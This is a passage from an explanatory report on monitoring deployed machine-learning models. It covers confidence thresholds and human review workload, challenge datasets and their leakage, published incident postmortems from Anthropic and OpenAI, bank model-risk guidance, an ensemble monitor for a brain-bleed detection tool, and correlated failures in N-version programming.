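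The reasons to use PITMonitor are therefore its guarantee, which ADWIN lacks when monitoring continues indefinitely, and its ability to detect overconfidence when accuracy has not changed. However, it also raises an alarm when calibration improves, though a plot of the recorded numbers shows the direction of the change. It also reacts more slowly after a long stable period, which is usual for a model that has worked well for years.

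### Stricter thresholds after an alarm

A drift alarm can trigger a stricter threshold immediately, without new labels. Saeed and colleagues prepared one threshold from ordinary data and another from two unfamiliar tasks, and switched to the stricter one after an alarm. They simulated streams of decisions in which the inputs changed halfway through. When the new inputs were general exam questions, the smaller model exceeded 10% error in 98% of streams with a fixed threshold. Switching thresholds reduced this to 44%, but the share of outputs released also fell, from 18% to 9%. For the larger model, the share of streams exceeding 10% error fell only from 100% to 84%.

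The switch made results worse in one case, that of the smaller model on the customer requests that often fitted none of the categories. The model released 5% of its outputs instead of 14%, but the share of streams above the limit rose from 20% to 38%. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate only if errors are more common among the additional outputs it holds than among those it still releases. At the plant, 40 of the 900 released outputs are wrong after the drift. If these errors are spread evenly across the confidence scores, holding another 100 outputs will catch about four of them and leave the error rate at 4.4%.

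A model's own confidence can reveal some shifts, although Lehmann and colleagues conclude from their tests that it cannot. In the simulated streams, a CUSUM chart of the probability of the model's top answer detected at least 97% of changes to an unfamiliar topic, after an average of six inputs for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. Average confidence can fall enough to reveal a change even when individual scores no longer identify the errors. The chart detected none of the label shifts, because each input still looked ordinary. A chi-square test on how often the model gave each answer detected at least 95% of these shifts.

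### Confidence from other signals

Confidence scores that use more than the highest probability can be better at ranking wrong outputs below correct ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's photograph experiments, the best method was to average the probabilities from five separately trained networks. Combining models helped less in the satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues, and for one encoder it made calibration worse under the heaviest clouds. They had trained only the final layer five times on the same encoder, so all five versions probably shared its weaknesses.

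Another option is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Lehmann and colleagues consider such signals promising but did not test them as a basis for holding outputs. Saeed and colleagues did, and found that distance alone separated errors from correct outputs little better than chance. When they added it to their learned score, the number of tests above the error limit, summed over three limits, rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Unfamiliar inputs were not always harder than familiar-looking ones. Distance was still useful for detecting that the stream as a whole had changed.

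Rabanser and Papernot describe a way to test whether a confidence score can be improved. Engineers use labelled cases to train a small additional model to predict which outputs are wrong. If this model identifies errors better than the existing confidence score does, the score is missing available information. The confidence score can also come from a second, separately developed model, which is a form of independent verification.

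### The reviewers' workload

If each review takes ten minutes, 100 held outputs a day require almost 17 hours of work, or more than two full shifts. The plant's random inspections cover only 20 machines. If the technicians can do only 50 reviews a day, the threshold has to be more lenient, and the error rate among released outputs will rise from 1.1% to 2.1%. The number of held outputs also varies by chance, usually between about 80 and 120 a day when the average is 100, so managers should plan for the busier days.

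The examples so far assume that reviewers always find the right answer. If they miss a tenth of the 30 errors among the held outputs, 13 wrong results a day get through instead of 10. Before the drift, 70 of the 100 held outputs are correct, so a tired reviewer may start to approve them without looking closely. Showing reviewers the reading without the model's output may help, since they then have to reach their own conclusion.

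A shift in the inputs can suddenly increase the review workload. In the language-model tests, the full system by Saeed and colleagues held back 67% of shifted inputs for the smaller model and 40% for the larger. If the plant's system held back 85%, the rate Lawal and colleagues report, the plant would have 850 reviews a day, about 140 hours of work. Neither study tested how well people review when the queue is that long. Managers therefore need to set a maximum queue length in advance. If the queue exceeds it, technicians stop using the model and return to their fixed inspection rounds.

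Reviews of held outputs cannot replace the 20 random inspections, because they never reveal the confident errors that the threshold lets through.

Rabanser and Papernot warn that a model may hold back far more outputs for some groups than for others, and that an institution could use low confidence as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid. A bank that sends uncertain loan applications to a human reviewer should therefore compare how often it holds applications from each group and how long those applicants wait for a decision.

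## Re-testing the model on a challenge dataset

A challenge dataset can reveal errors the model makes with high confidence within minutes, because engineers know the right answers before the model runs. The compressor plant's 20 random inspections also reveal such errors, but two weeks late. To use a challenge dataset, the plant's engineers would store old readings with confirmed answers, run them through the system every night and before each software update, and count the wrong outputs.

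### What fixed cases can and cannot reveal

Since the cases stay the same, a lasting change in the score must come from the model's weights, its settings, or the software that delivers the inputs and returns the outputs. Re-testing can therefore reveal that a server has loaded last year's model, that an update has changed the units of a pressure channel, or that a provider has altered its language model.

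A fixed challenge dataset cannot detect a change in the world. After the plant has fitted its new seals, some stored readings labelled "normal" should be labelled "inspect". If nobody updates those labels, the model still scores 96% while it makes more errors on live readings. A model that engineers have correctly retrained for the new seals will lose points wherever its correct answers differ from the old labels.

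The mix of cases in the challenge dataset also stays the same, so covariate shift or label shift does not change the model's overall score on it. Scoring each group of cases separately partly solves this. Engineers can then estimate the live error rate by weighting the full-load and part-load error rates by the current share of each kind of reading.

### Choosing the cases

The plant needs three kinds of case, and should count the errors in each separately.

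Routine cases show whether ordinary performance has changed. The plant can take 200 of them from its random inspections, spread over a year to cover every season and load. Cases staff picked by hand would probably be too clear-cut, since people remember the striking ones.

Rare, dangerous cases need to be overrepresented in the challenge dataset. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a bearing about to fail, 200 random readings will probably contain none. Engineers can collect such cases from old breakdowns or from other plants. As with a threshold, 45 cases without an error are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5%, provided that future failures resemble the stored ones.

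Known past failures are cases that the system once got wrong and engineers then fixed. A single new error on these cases is reason enough to investigate, because it suggests that an update has undone a fix. Engineers can infer little about the overall error rate from these cases, because they chose them for their difficulty.

Every answer needs checking before it goes into the set. In *Humanity's First Exam*, before testing 18 language models on questions that are easy for people, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 questions to four people with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. About 20% of the responses were wrong, and a reviewer attributed nearly all of these to human error. The researchers dropped 64 questions that too few people had solved. They then audited the other 251, each with four reworded versions, and removed 115 because of ambiguous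 wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or unfaithful rewording. A plant that relies on one technician's verdict for each stored reading should expect some wrong answers in its key. Getting two independent verdicts and discussing every disagreement would remove most of them.

Scores for small groups are much less reliable than the overall score. Suppose 20 of the 200 routine readings come from part load, where the model normally errs on 12%. To keep false alarms below 1%, the engineers would have to set the limit at seven errors. If the part-load error rate doubled to 24%, the group would reach that limit in only 18% of runs. With 200 part-load readings and a limit that also kept false alarms below 1%, the test would detect the same increase in about 98% of runs. The plant should therefore choose a few groups where errors matter most and collect enough cases for each.

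### Keeping the set secret

A model trained on the challenge cases can memorize the correct answers and still fail on new cases. At the plant, the challenge cases are most likely to leak in during retraining, because the inspection records that supply new training data also contain the challenge readings. Even without them, the training data could include near-copies, such as readings taken a minute later from the same machine. Engineers should therefore reserve whole machines or whole weeks for the challenge set instead of single readings.

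Information also leaks whenever engineers use the challenge set to choose between versions of a model. If they compare ten versions that are all wrong 4% of the time, and the versions err independently, the best will make about four errors on 200 cases instead of the expected eight, so its error rate will appear to be 2% purely by luck. Engineers can avoid this problem by comparing versions on a separate development set and keeping the challenge set for checking the system in service.

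Kelly and colleagues publish 112 of their 544 questions and keep the other 432 private. The public questions give nearly the same ranking of models as the full set, so outsiders can study the test without seeing most of it. A company that rents a language model sends the questions to the provider with every run, so its contract should forbid the provider to train on them. The company could also leave part of the set with an outside validator.

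### Running the set through the live system

The challenge cases must enter the system at the same point as live data. If engineers feed stored readings straight into the model, they bypass the step that converts pressure units, and a fault in that step will not affect the score. Even a challenge dataset that starts from recorded sensor signals can't test the sensor itself.

The test readings need a hidden tag so that nobody sends a technician to a machine because of last year's data. The tag should take effect only after the model has returned its output, since software that recognizes a test earlier may handle it differently. The readings also have to stay out of the drift detectors' data.

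Kelly and colleagues separated wrong answers from refusals, answers that hit the length limit, and faults in the test software. Wrong answers made up 95% of the 5,823 failed attempts. Engineers at the plant should also record these categories separately, because a sudden rise in refusals may be drift but a crashed test script is not.

### How many cases are needed

The binomial distribution gives the number of errors to expect by chance. If each of n cases has probability p of a wrong output, independently of the others, the chance of at least c errors is:

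Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The sum runs from i = c to n. Engineers choose the smallest c for which this chance is below the false-alarm rate they can accept, here 1% per run. They then replace p with the error rate they want to detect. For the compressor model, with a normal error rate of 4%, the results are:

| Cases | Alarm at this many errors | False alarms per run | Runs that detect a doubling to 8% |
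|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 200 | 16 | 0.7% | 54% |
| 500 | 32 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 56 | 0.8% | over 99% |

If the error rate doubles, a run of 200 cases has little better than an even chance of detecting it. A limit of 15 errors would improve that chance, but it would also raise a false alarm in 1.5% of runs.

These figures apply exactly if the plant draws new cases for each run. If it reuses a fixed set of 200 readings, it should get the same 200 outputs every night, because a classifier like the plant's normally has no randomness. If even one output changes, something in the system has changed, even if the total is still eight errors. Comparing confidence scores is more sensitive, because a slight fault may shift every score without changing any answer. New hardware can alter the last decimals through rounding, so engineers should allow a small tolerance.

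Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary from run to run. Engineers should first run the set several times on the working system, since these 200 cases may be harder or easier than average. They can also compare runs case by case. For example, errors might rise from eight to 15, just below the limit. If all eight original errors remain, seven cases have got worse and none has improved, which is stronger evidence of a real change than the total alone. Without a real change, each case that switched would have been as likely to improve as to get worse, so the chance of all seven getting worse would be 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

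Running the same 200 cases again reduces the effect of the model's randomness but does not make up for too few cases. If none of them involves a fault at part load, even a hundred runs will not show how the model handles such a fault.

### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two accounts of declines in quality that its tests failed to prevent. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models; the models themselves had not changed.

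The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error sent 0.8% of ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version, which gave worse answers. The upcoming version could take inputs of up to a million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share of misrouted requests began to grow. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

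Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many people, because each user sends many messages. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had much more trouble than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services had far fewer problems. At Amazon, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%.

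The second fault came from a wrong setting that engineers introduced on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

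The third fault dates from 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates). Engineers rewrote the code that selects the next token and removed a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips. Without it, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug affected the model Haiku 3.5 and perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Its effects depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by the second and third faults.

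Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Engineers deployed a fix for that fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and finished installing it on the company's own platform and Google's by 16 September. They reversed the second change after eight days. They reversed the third for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after further complaints.

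Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change.

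The failure is unsurprising given the binomial arithmetic. When the first fault affected 0.8% of requests, it would have touched an average of 1.6 cases in a set of 200, and none in 20% of runs. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a normal error rate of 4% would have risen only to about 4.8%. Engineers would need about 7,000 cases to detect that rise in 80% of runs while keeping false alarms below 1%. When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, it would have touched about 32 of the 200 cases. But if it had turned a right answer into a wrong one in only a tenth of those, the number of errors would have reached the set's limit in just 9% of runs.

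The company responded by developing evaluations that better separate working software from broken software, and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems matters more for the routing fault, which existed only in live traffic. Engineers also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, began work on tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and added a test for unexpected characters to the release process. Any company could run a similar check on every live response, because detecting Thai characters in an English reply doesn't require knowing the right answer.

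### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The promised evaluations did not prevent a second decline the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the products built around the models. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) noticed nothing, and a challenge dataset run through the API would not have detected the decline either.

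On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and managers accepted the loss. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The mistake was in deciding how much loss to accept, so more test cases would not have helped.

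The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which short tests never reproduce, and two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

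On 16 April, the company added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message, to make the new model Opus 4.7 less wordy. The instruction limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

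Anthropic reports no loss of score for the three changes other than that 3%, and gives no shares of traffic. A loss this small is hard to detect. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a challenge dataset would need about 1,800 tasks to detect the drop in 80% of runs while keeping false alarms below 1%. Engineers who run many test suites can also expect one to show a small drop by chance, though a drop in both models is somewhat better evidence of a real decline.

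As in 2025, the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation, and the changes reached different users at different times. Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and continues to test prompts line by line. It also promised to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Changes that might reduce quality will have a longer trial period and reach users gradually. In a later test of code review, the newer Opus 4.7 found the March bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not, so the company is giving its review tool access to more code.

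The March bug shows why it is useful to include cases with a conversation history in a challenge set. The set for a bank's customer-service assistant, for example, needs stored conversations that resume after a long pause, run past the usual length or switch subject, because single questions test only the first turn.

### Repeated runs and close variants

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, criticizes testing models only once. A language model's answers vary from run to run, and a model that can solve a problem in one wording may fail when the wording changes.

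Kelly and colleagues measured both kinds of inconsistency. Each of their 136 families contains four closely related questions, which differ in names, word order or the layout of an image. They asked every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A question answered correctly five times out of six scores 83% on the ordinary measure but only 33% on this one. Multiplying the scores for the four related questions gives the chance that 16 answers in a row are correct.

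The models did much worse on this stricter measure, called family pass^4. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on single attempts to 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 95.6% to 80.5%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since one error in 16 answers makes the whole family count as failed. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. Among the 12 best models, most families with an error had errors on only one of the four questions. Testing a single version of each question would therefore have missed many of these weaknesses.

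The researchers also varied the reasoning effort, the setting that Anthropic had lowered in Claude Code. When they reduced it from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, single-attempt accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points and the stricter score by 17.4. The stricter score fell almost four times as much, but its margin of error was also three to four times as wide, so it was only slightly better at distinguishing the two settings. Its main use is to show operators how often they can rely on the model several times in a row.

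A challenge set can use the same design on a smaller scale. Two hundred cases with four versions each and six runs per version require 4,800 answers, which may be too many to run every night but manageable before a major update. For the compressor model, repeated runs add no information, but testing variants does. Engineers can change a stored temperature by less than the sensor's error and check that the output stays the same.

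### How a challenge set ages

SWE-bench Verified shows that a carefully made test can lose its value within 18 months. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to measure how well AI models fix software faults. Each problem came from a public project, and automatic tests checked whether the fix was correct. Three engineers reviewed each candidate problem, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed.

OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never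 mentioned, and others checked for features it did not specify. These 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84%. The page *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, cites an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

The second problem was leakage, because the projects are public and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail that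 was in the release notes but not in the problem's description. By then, a higher score could mean that a model had seen more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, or 34%, to be broken. The company's own automated review, with a final human check, found that 27% were broken. The best models had already passed 80% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, which was possible because some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

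Passing an automatic test may also be weaker evidence of quality than it seems. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, asked four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs.

A change in the test software can also look like a change in the model. In February 2026, scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its tools and raised the limits on how much text a model could use. Engineers at the plant should therefore give the test software a version number and run both the old and new versions on the same model after every change.

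SWE-bench Verified is only partly comparable to a plant's private challenge set. It was public and ranked competing models, so it lost much of its use once the best models had similar scores. A plant's set only has to show that the system works as it did before. Cases that the model always gets right are useful for this, because any failure on them is a clear sign that something has changed. But errors in the answer key and leaks into training data can affect a private set just as badly.

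### Refreshing the set

Engineers need a written rule for removing a case from the dataset. Good reasons are that its answer is no longer right, the equipment no longer exists, or the case has leaked into training data. A poor score is not a good reason, because removing the cases a model fails would hide any decline in its performance. When the plant fits new seals, someone has to review every stored answer that depends on vibration before the next test run.

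New cases should come from recent random inspections and from errors that operators have found. The plant might replace a tenth of its routine cases every three months. It should first run the old and new sets on the same system, because a difference in difficulty would otherwise look like drift. If the model makes eight errors on the old set and 12 on the new one, the plant has to change the alarm limit as well. A sudden gap between scores on old and new cases can also be a sign of leakage or of a change in real-world conditions, and labels for the new cases can show which.

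Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. A plant can keep such a trail as a simple log of who confirmed each answer and when, who has seen each case, and why anyone changed or removed it. Engineers can also test the challenge dataset by introducing a known fault into a copy of the system and checking that the score falls.

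## Having the model verified independently

The engineers who assemble a challenge dataset are often the people who built the model, so the test can repeat their mistakes. If they wrongly believe that early bearing wear is harmless, they will label it "normal" in both the training data and the challenge dataset, and the model's failure to detect it will be scored as correct. Independent verification is meant to find such mistakes.

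Independent verification can mean either a review or a cross-check. In a review, experts from outside the development team examine the whole model before it goes into service and at intervals afterwards. In a cross-check, another system judges each output as the model produces it. A review can keep a bad model out of service, but it can take weeks and can't stop individual wrong outputs. A cross-check can stop them within seconds, but only if the checking system doesn't make the same mistake.

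### Review by people outside the development team

US bank supervisors have published detailed guidance on reviewing models. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which it issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026. It replaced the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7.

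Both letters rest on effective challenge, in which objective experts criticize a model and get its faults corrected. Under the 2026 guidance, these experts need enough knowledge to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to force a change. A consultant who understands the compressor model but whose report the managers can ignore does not provide effective challenge.

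The agencies divide validation, the formal review of a model, into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. If there is little theory to check, they can study which inputs drive the outputs or compare the model with others. At the plant, a reviewer should ask why so few of the training readings come from part load.
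- **Outcomes analysis.** Reviewers compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. The plant's 20 random inspections a day supply the outcomes. If the errors exceed limits that the organization has set, it may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check whether the model still performs as expected after changes in products, customers, data or markets, and follow procedures for responding to problems. Drift detectors and error charts belong here.

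Validation should normally come before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the agencies advise banks to explain the model's limitations to everyone concerned and add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank might let an unvalidated fraud model flag payments for staff to examine but not let it block them.

Banks also buy models from vendors who keep the code, data or methods secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the same principles to apply to these models. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If the bank adapts the model to its own business, it should document and test the changes. The buyer can rely most on comparing outputs with outcomes, because this needs no cooperation from the vendor.

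The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which the agencies call new and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not the language model that answers its customers, so the bank has to choose its own controls for the language model. The OCC said in its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

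### How separate the reviewers should be

In 2011, the Federal Reserve generally expected validators to be staff who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation themselves, but an independent party had to review that work critically and do additional checks. Banks were to review every model at least once a year.

The 2026 letter drops the yearly minimum and the description of who the validators should be. The Federal Reserve and its partners now say that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". They still want reviewers independent enough to stay objective, and still warn that development and validation groups can have conflicting incentives. But a bank can now argue that a thorough review by a colleague of the developers is enough.

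There are sensible reasons for the change. In a small organization, the only two people who understand a model may work side by side, and a reviewer from a separate department might only be able to work through a checklist. A yearly review of a stable model with little influence on decisions also takes time that would be better spent on a riskier model. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation.

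American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the opposing case. It attributes part of the 2008 losses to models that underestimated how closely risks were connected, at institutions with too little independent challenge. It also warns banks not to rely too much on the word "guidance". The US Government Accountability Office concluded that the 2011 letter was in effect a rule, and the article predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks challenge their models.

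Some of the article's examples fit the new guidance better than the old. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors, so both had the right formal structure and still failed. A better argument for separation is that outsiders can verify it easily. A supervisor can find out in a minute whom a validator reports to, but has to repeat part of the work to judge whether the review was rigorous. Developers who review a colleague's model may also believe they have been thorough while sharing all the colleague's assumptions.

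The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback for the change, not measurements of how many faults each arrangement finds. Until such measurements exist, it is safer to keep reviewers separate from developers wherever a wrong output would have serious consequences, and to require evidence that the reviewers did their own work. A reviewer who only recalculates the error rate from the developers' labels will repeat any mistakes in those labels. At the plant, an engineer from a sister plant could instead choose 200 machines at random and have technicians inspect them without seeing the model's outputs.

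### Five networks that check a brain-scan tool

Radiologists who use a commercial AI tool often can't see its confidence scores, so they can't set a confidence threshold. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a cross-check that needs only the tool's final answer. They call it the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). They tested it mainly on a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The EMM works in four steps:

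1. Before deployment, engineers train five neural networks with different architectures to detect brain bleeds. The researchers used 18,370 scans from a public collection.
2. Each network examines the same scan as the commercial tool and answers "bleed" or "no bleed".
3. Software counts how many of the five networks agree with the tool. This share, from 0% to 100%, serves as the confidence in the tool's answer.
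4. The software assigns the scan to one of three groups, according to the tool's answer and the level of agreement.

| Tool's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

Each group calls for a different action. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), suggests that the radiologist proceed with certainty, take a closer look or seek a second opinion. In the original paper, the radiologist can also set aside the tool's answer when confidence has decreased and read the scan conventionally.

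The researchers ran the system on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong much less often when all five networks agreed with it, on 9% of those scans compared with 35% of the rest and 20% overall. However, the errors with full agreement are the most dangerous, because the system presents full agreement to the radiologist as a reason for more confidence. The tool missed 532 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of them. These 117 made up 12% of the 964 "no bleed" answers with full agreement.

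Independent networks would almost never have produced this result. Even if each network performed very poorly and missed half of all bleeds, all five would miss the same one only once in 32 times, which would account for about 17 of the tool's 532 missed bleeds instead of 117. Fang and colleagues found that the errors all five networks made mostly involved extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, which are difficult for any system looking at the same image.

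### How the benefit depends on the number of bleeds

The value of the warnings also depends on how common brain bleeds are. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate groups in which 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. They assumed that radiologists always correct a wrong answer after a warning, and compared the gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms (warnings about right answers).

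For "bleed" answers, the gain in accuracy grew as bleeds became rarer, because more of these answers were wrong. Accuracy rose by 4.7% of its original value at a prevalence of 30%, by 11% at 15% and by 38% at 5%. Over the same range, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.89% to 0.14%. For "no bleed" answers, the gain shrank from 3.4% to 0.41% as prevalence fell, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 1.4%. The researchers concluded that warnings about "no bleed" answers were worthwhile only at 30% prevalence.

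These percentages are hard to compare because they have different bases. The gains are relative to the accuracy of one kind of answer, while the false-alarm rates fit the other results only as shares of all scans. Converting both into scans gives these approximate numbers per 1,000:

| Patients with a bleed | False "bleed" answers caught | False alarms on "bleed" answers | Missed bleeds caught | False alarms on "no bleed" answers |
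|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 4 or 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

At 30%, a warning about a "bleed" answer is therefore right only about half the time. At 5%, warnings about "no bleed" answers find four missed bleeds per 1,000 scans but also lead to 14 unnecessary reviews. A hospital may well accept three or four extra readings to find one bleed, so it should work out these numbers for its own patients before switching off the warnings.

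The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the agreement levels on the same scans they used to measure the benefit, and because real radiologists will not correct every error. In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues also report differences in performance between genders, age groups and racial groups. They suggest that a change in the usual level of agreement could reveal drift, but the original study did not test this.

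The maker of the commercial tool has not disclosed the tool's training data, so the researchers don't know whether it includes the public collection used to train their five networks. If it does, the networks are less independent of the tool than they seem.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used neural networks to check each other. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. The flap control system of the Airbus A310, for example, runs two versions and disconnects if they disagree. If two versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, both will fail on only one input in a million.

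Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

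Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes.

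*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists ambiguous specifications among the causes of these shared failures. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and believed instead that the common faults arose because parts of the problem were hard. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how teams work would do little to prevent shared failures.

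The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. The researchers concluded only that engineers overestimate the reliability of N-version programming when they assume the versions fail independently, not that the technique is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined five such systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large.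 The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the AI systems.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average would be about 173, so voting mainly protected against that program. Almost a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 415 cases each, because two or more of their members shared a fault.

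### Language models that judge other language models

Companies often use one language model to check another's answers because human reviewers are slow and expensive. To catch an error, the checking model has to be right where the other is wrong. Several studies show that this happens less often than one might hope.

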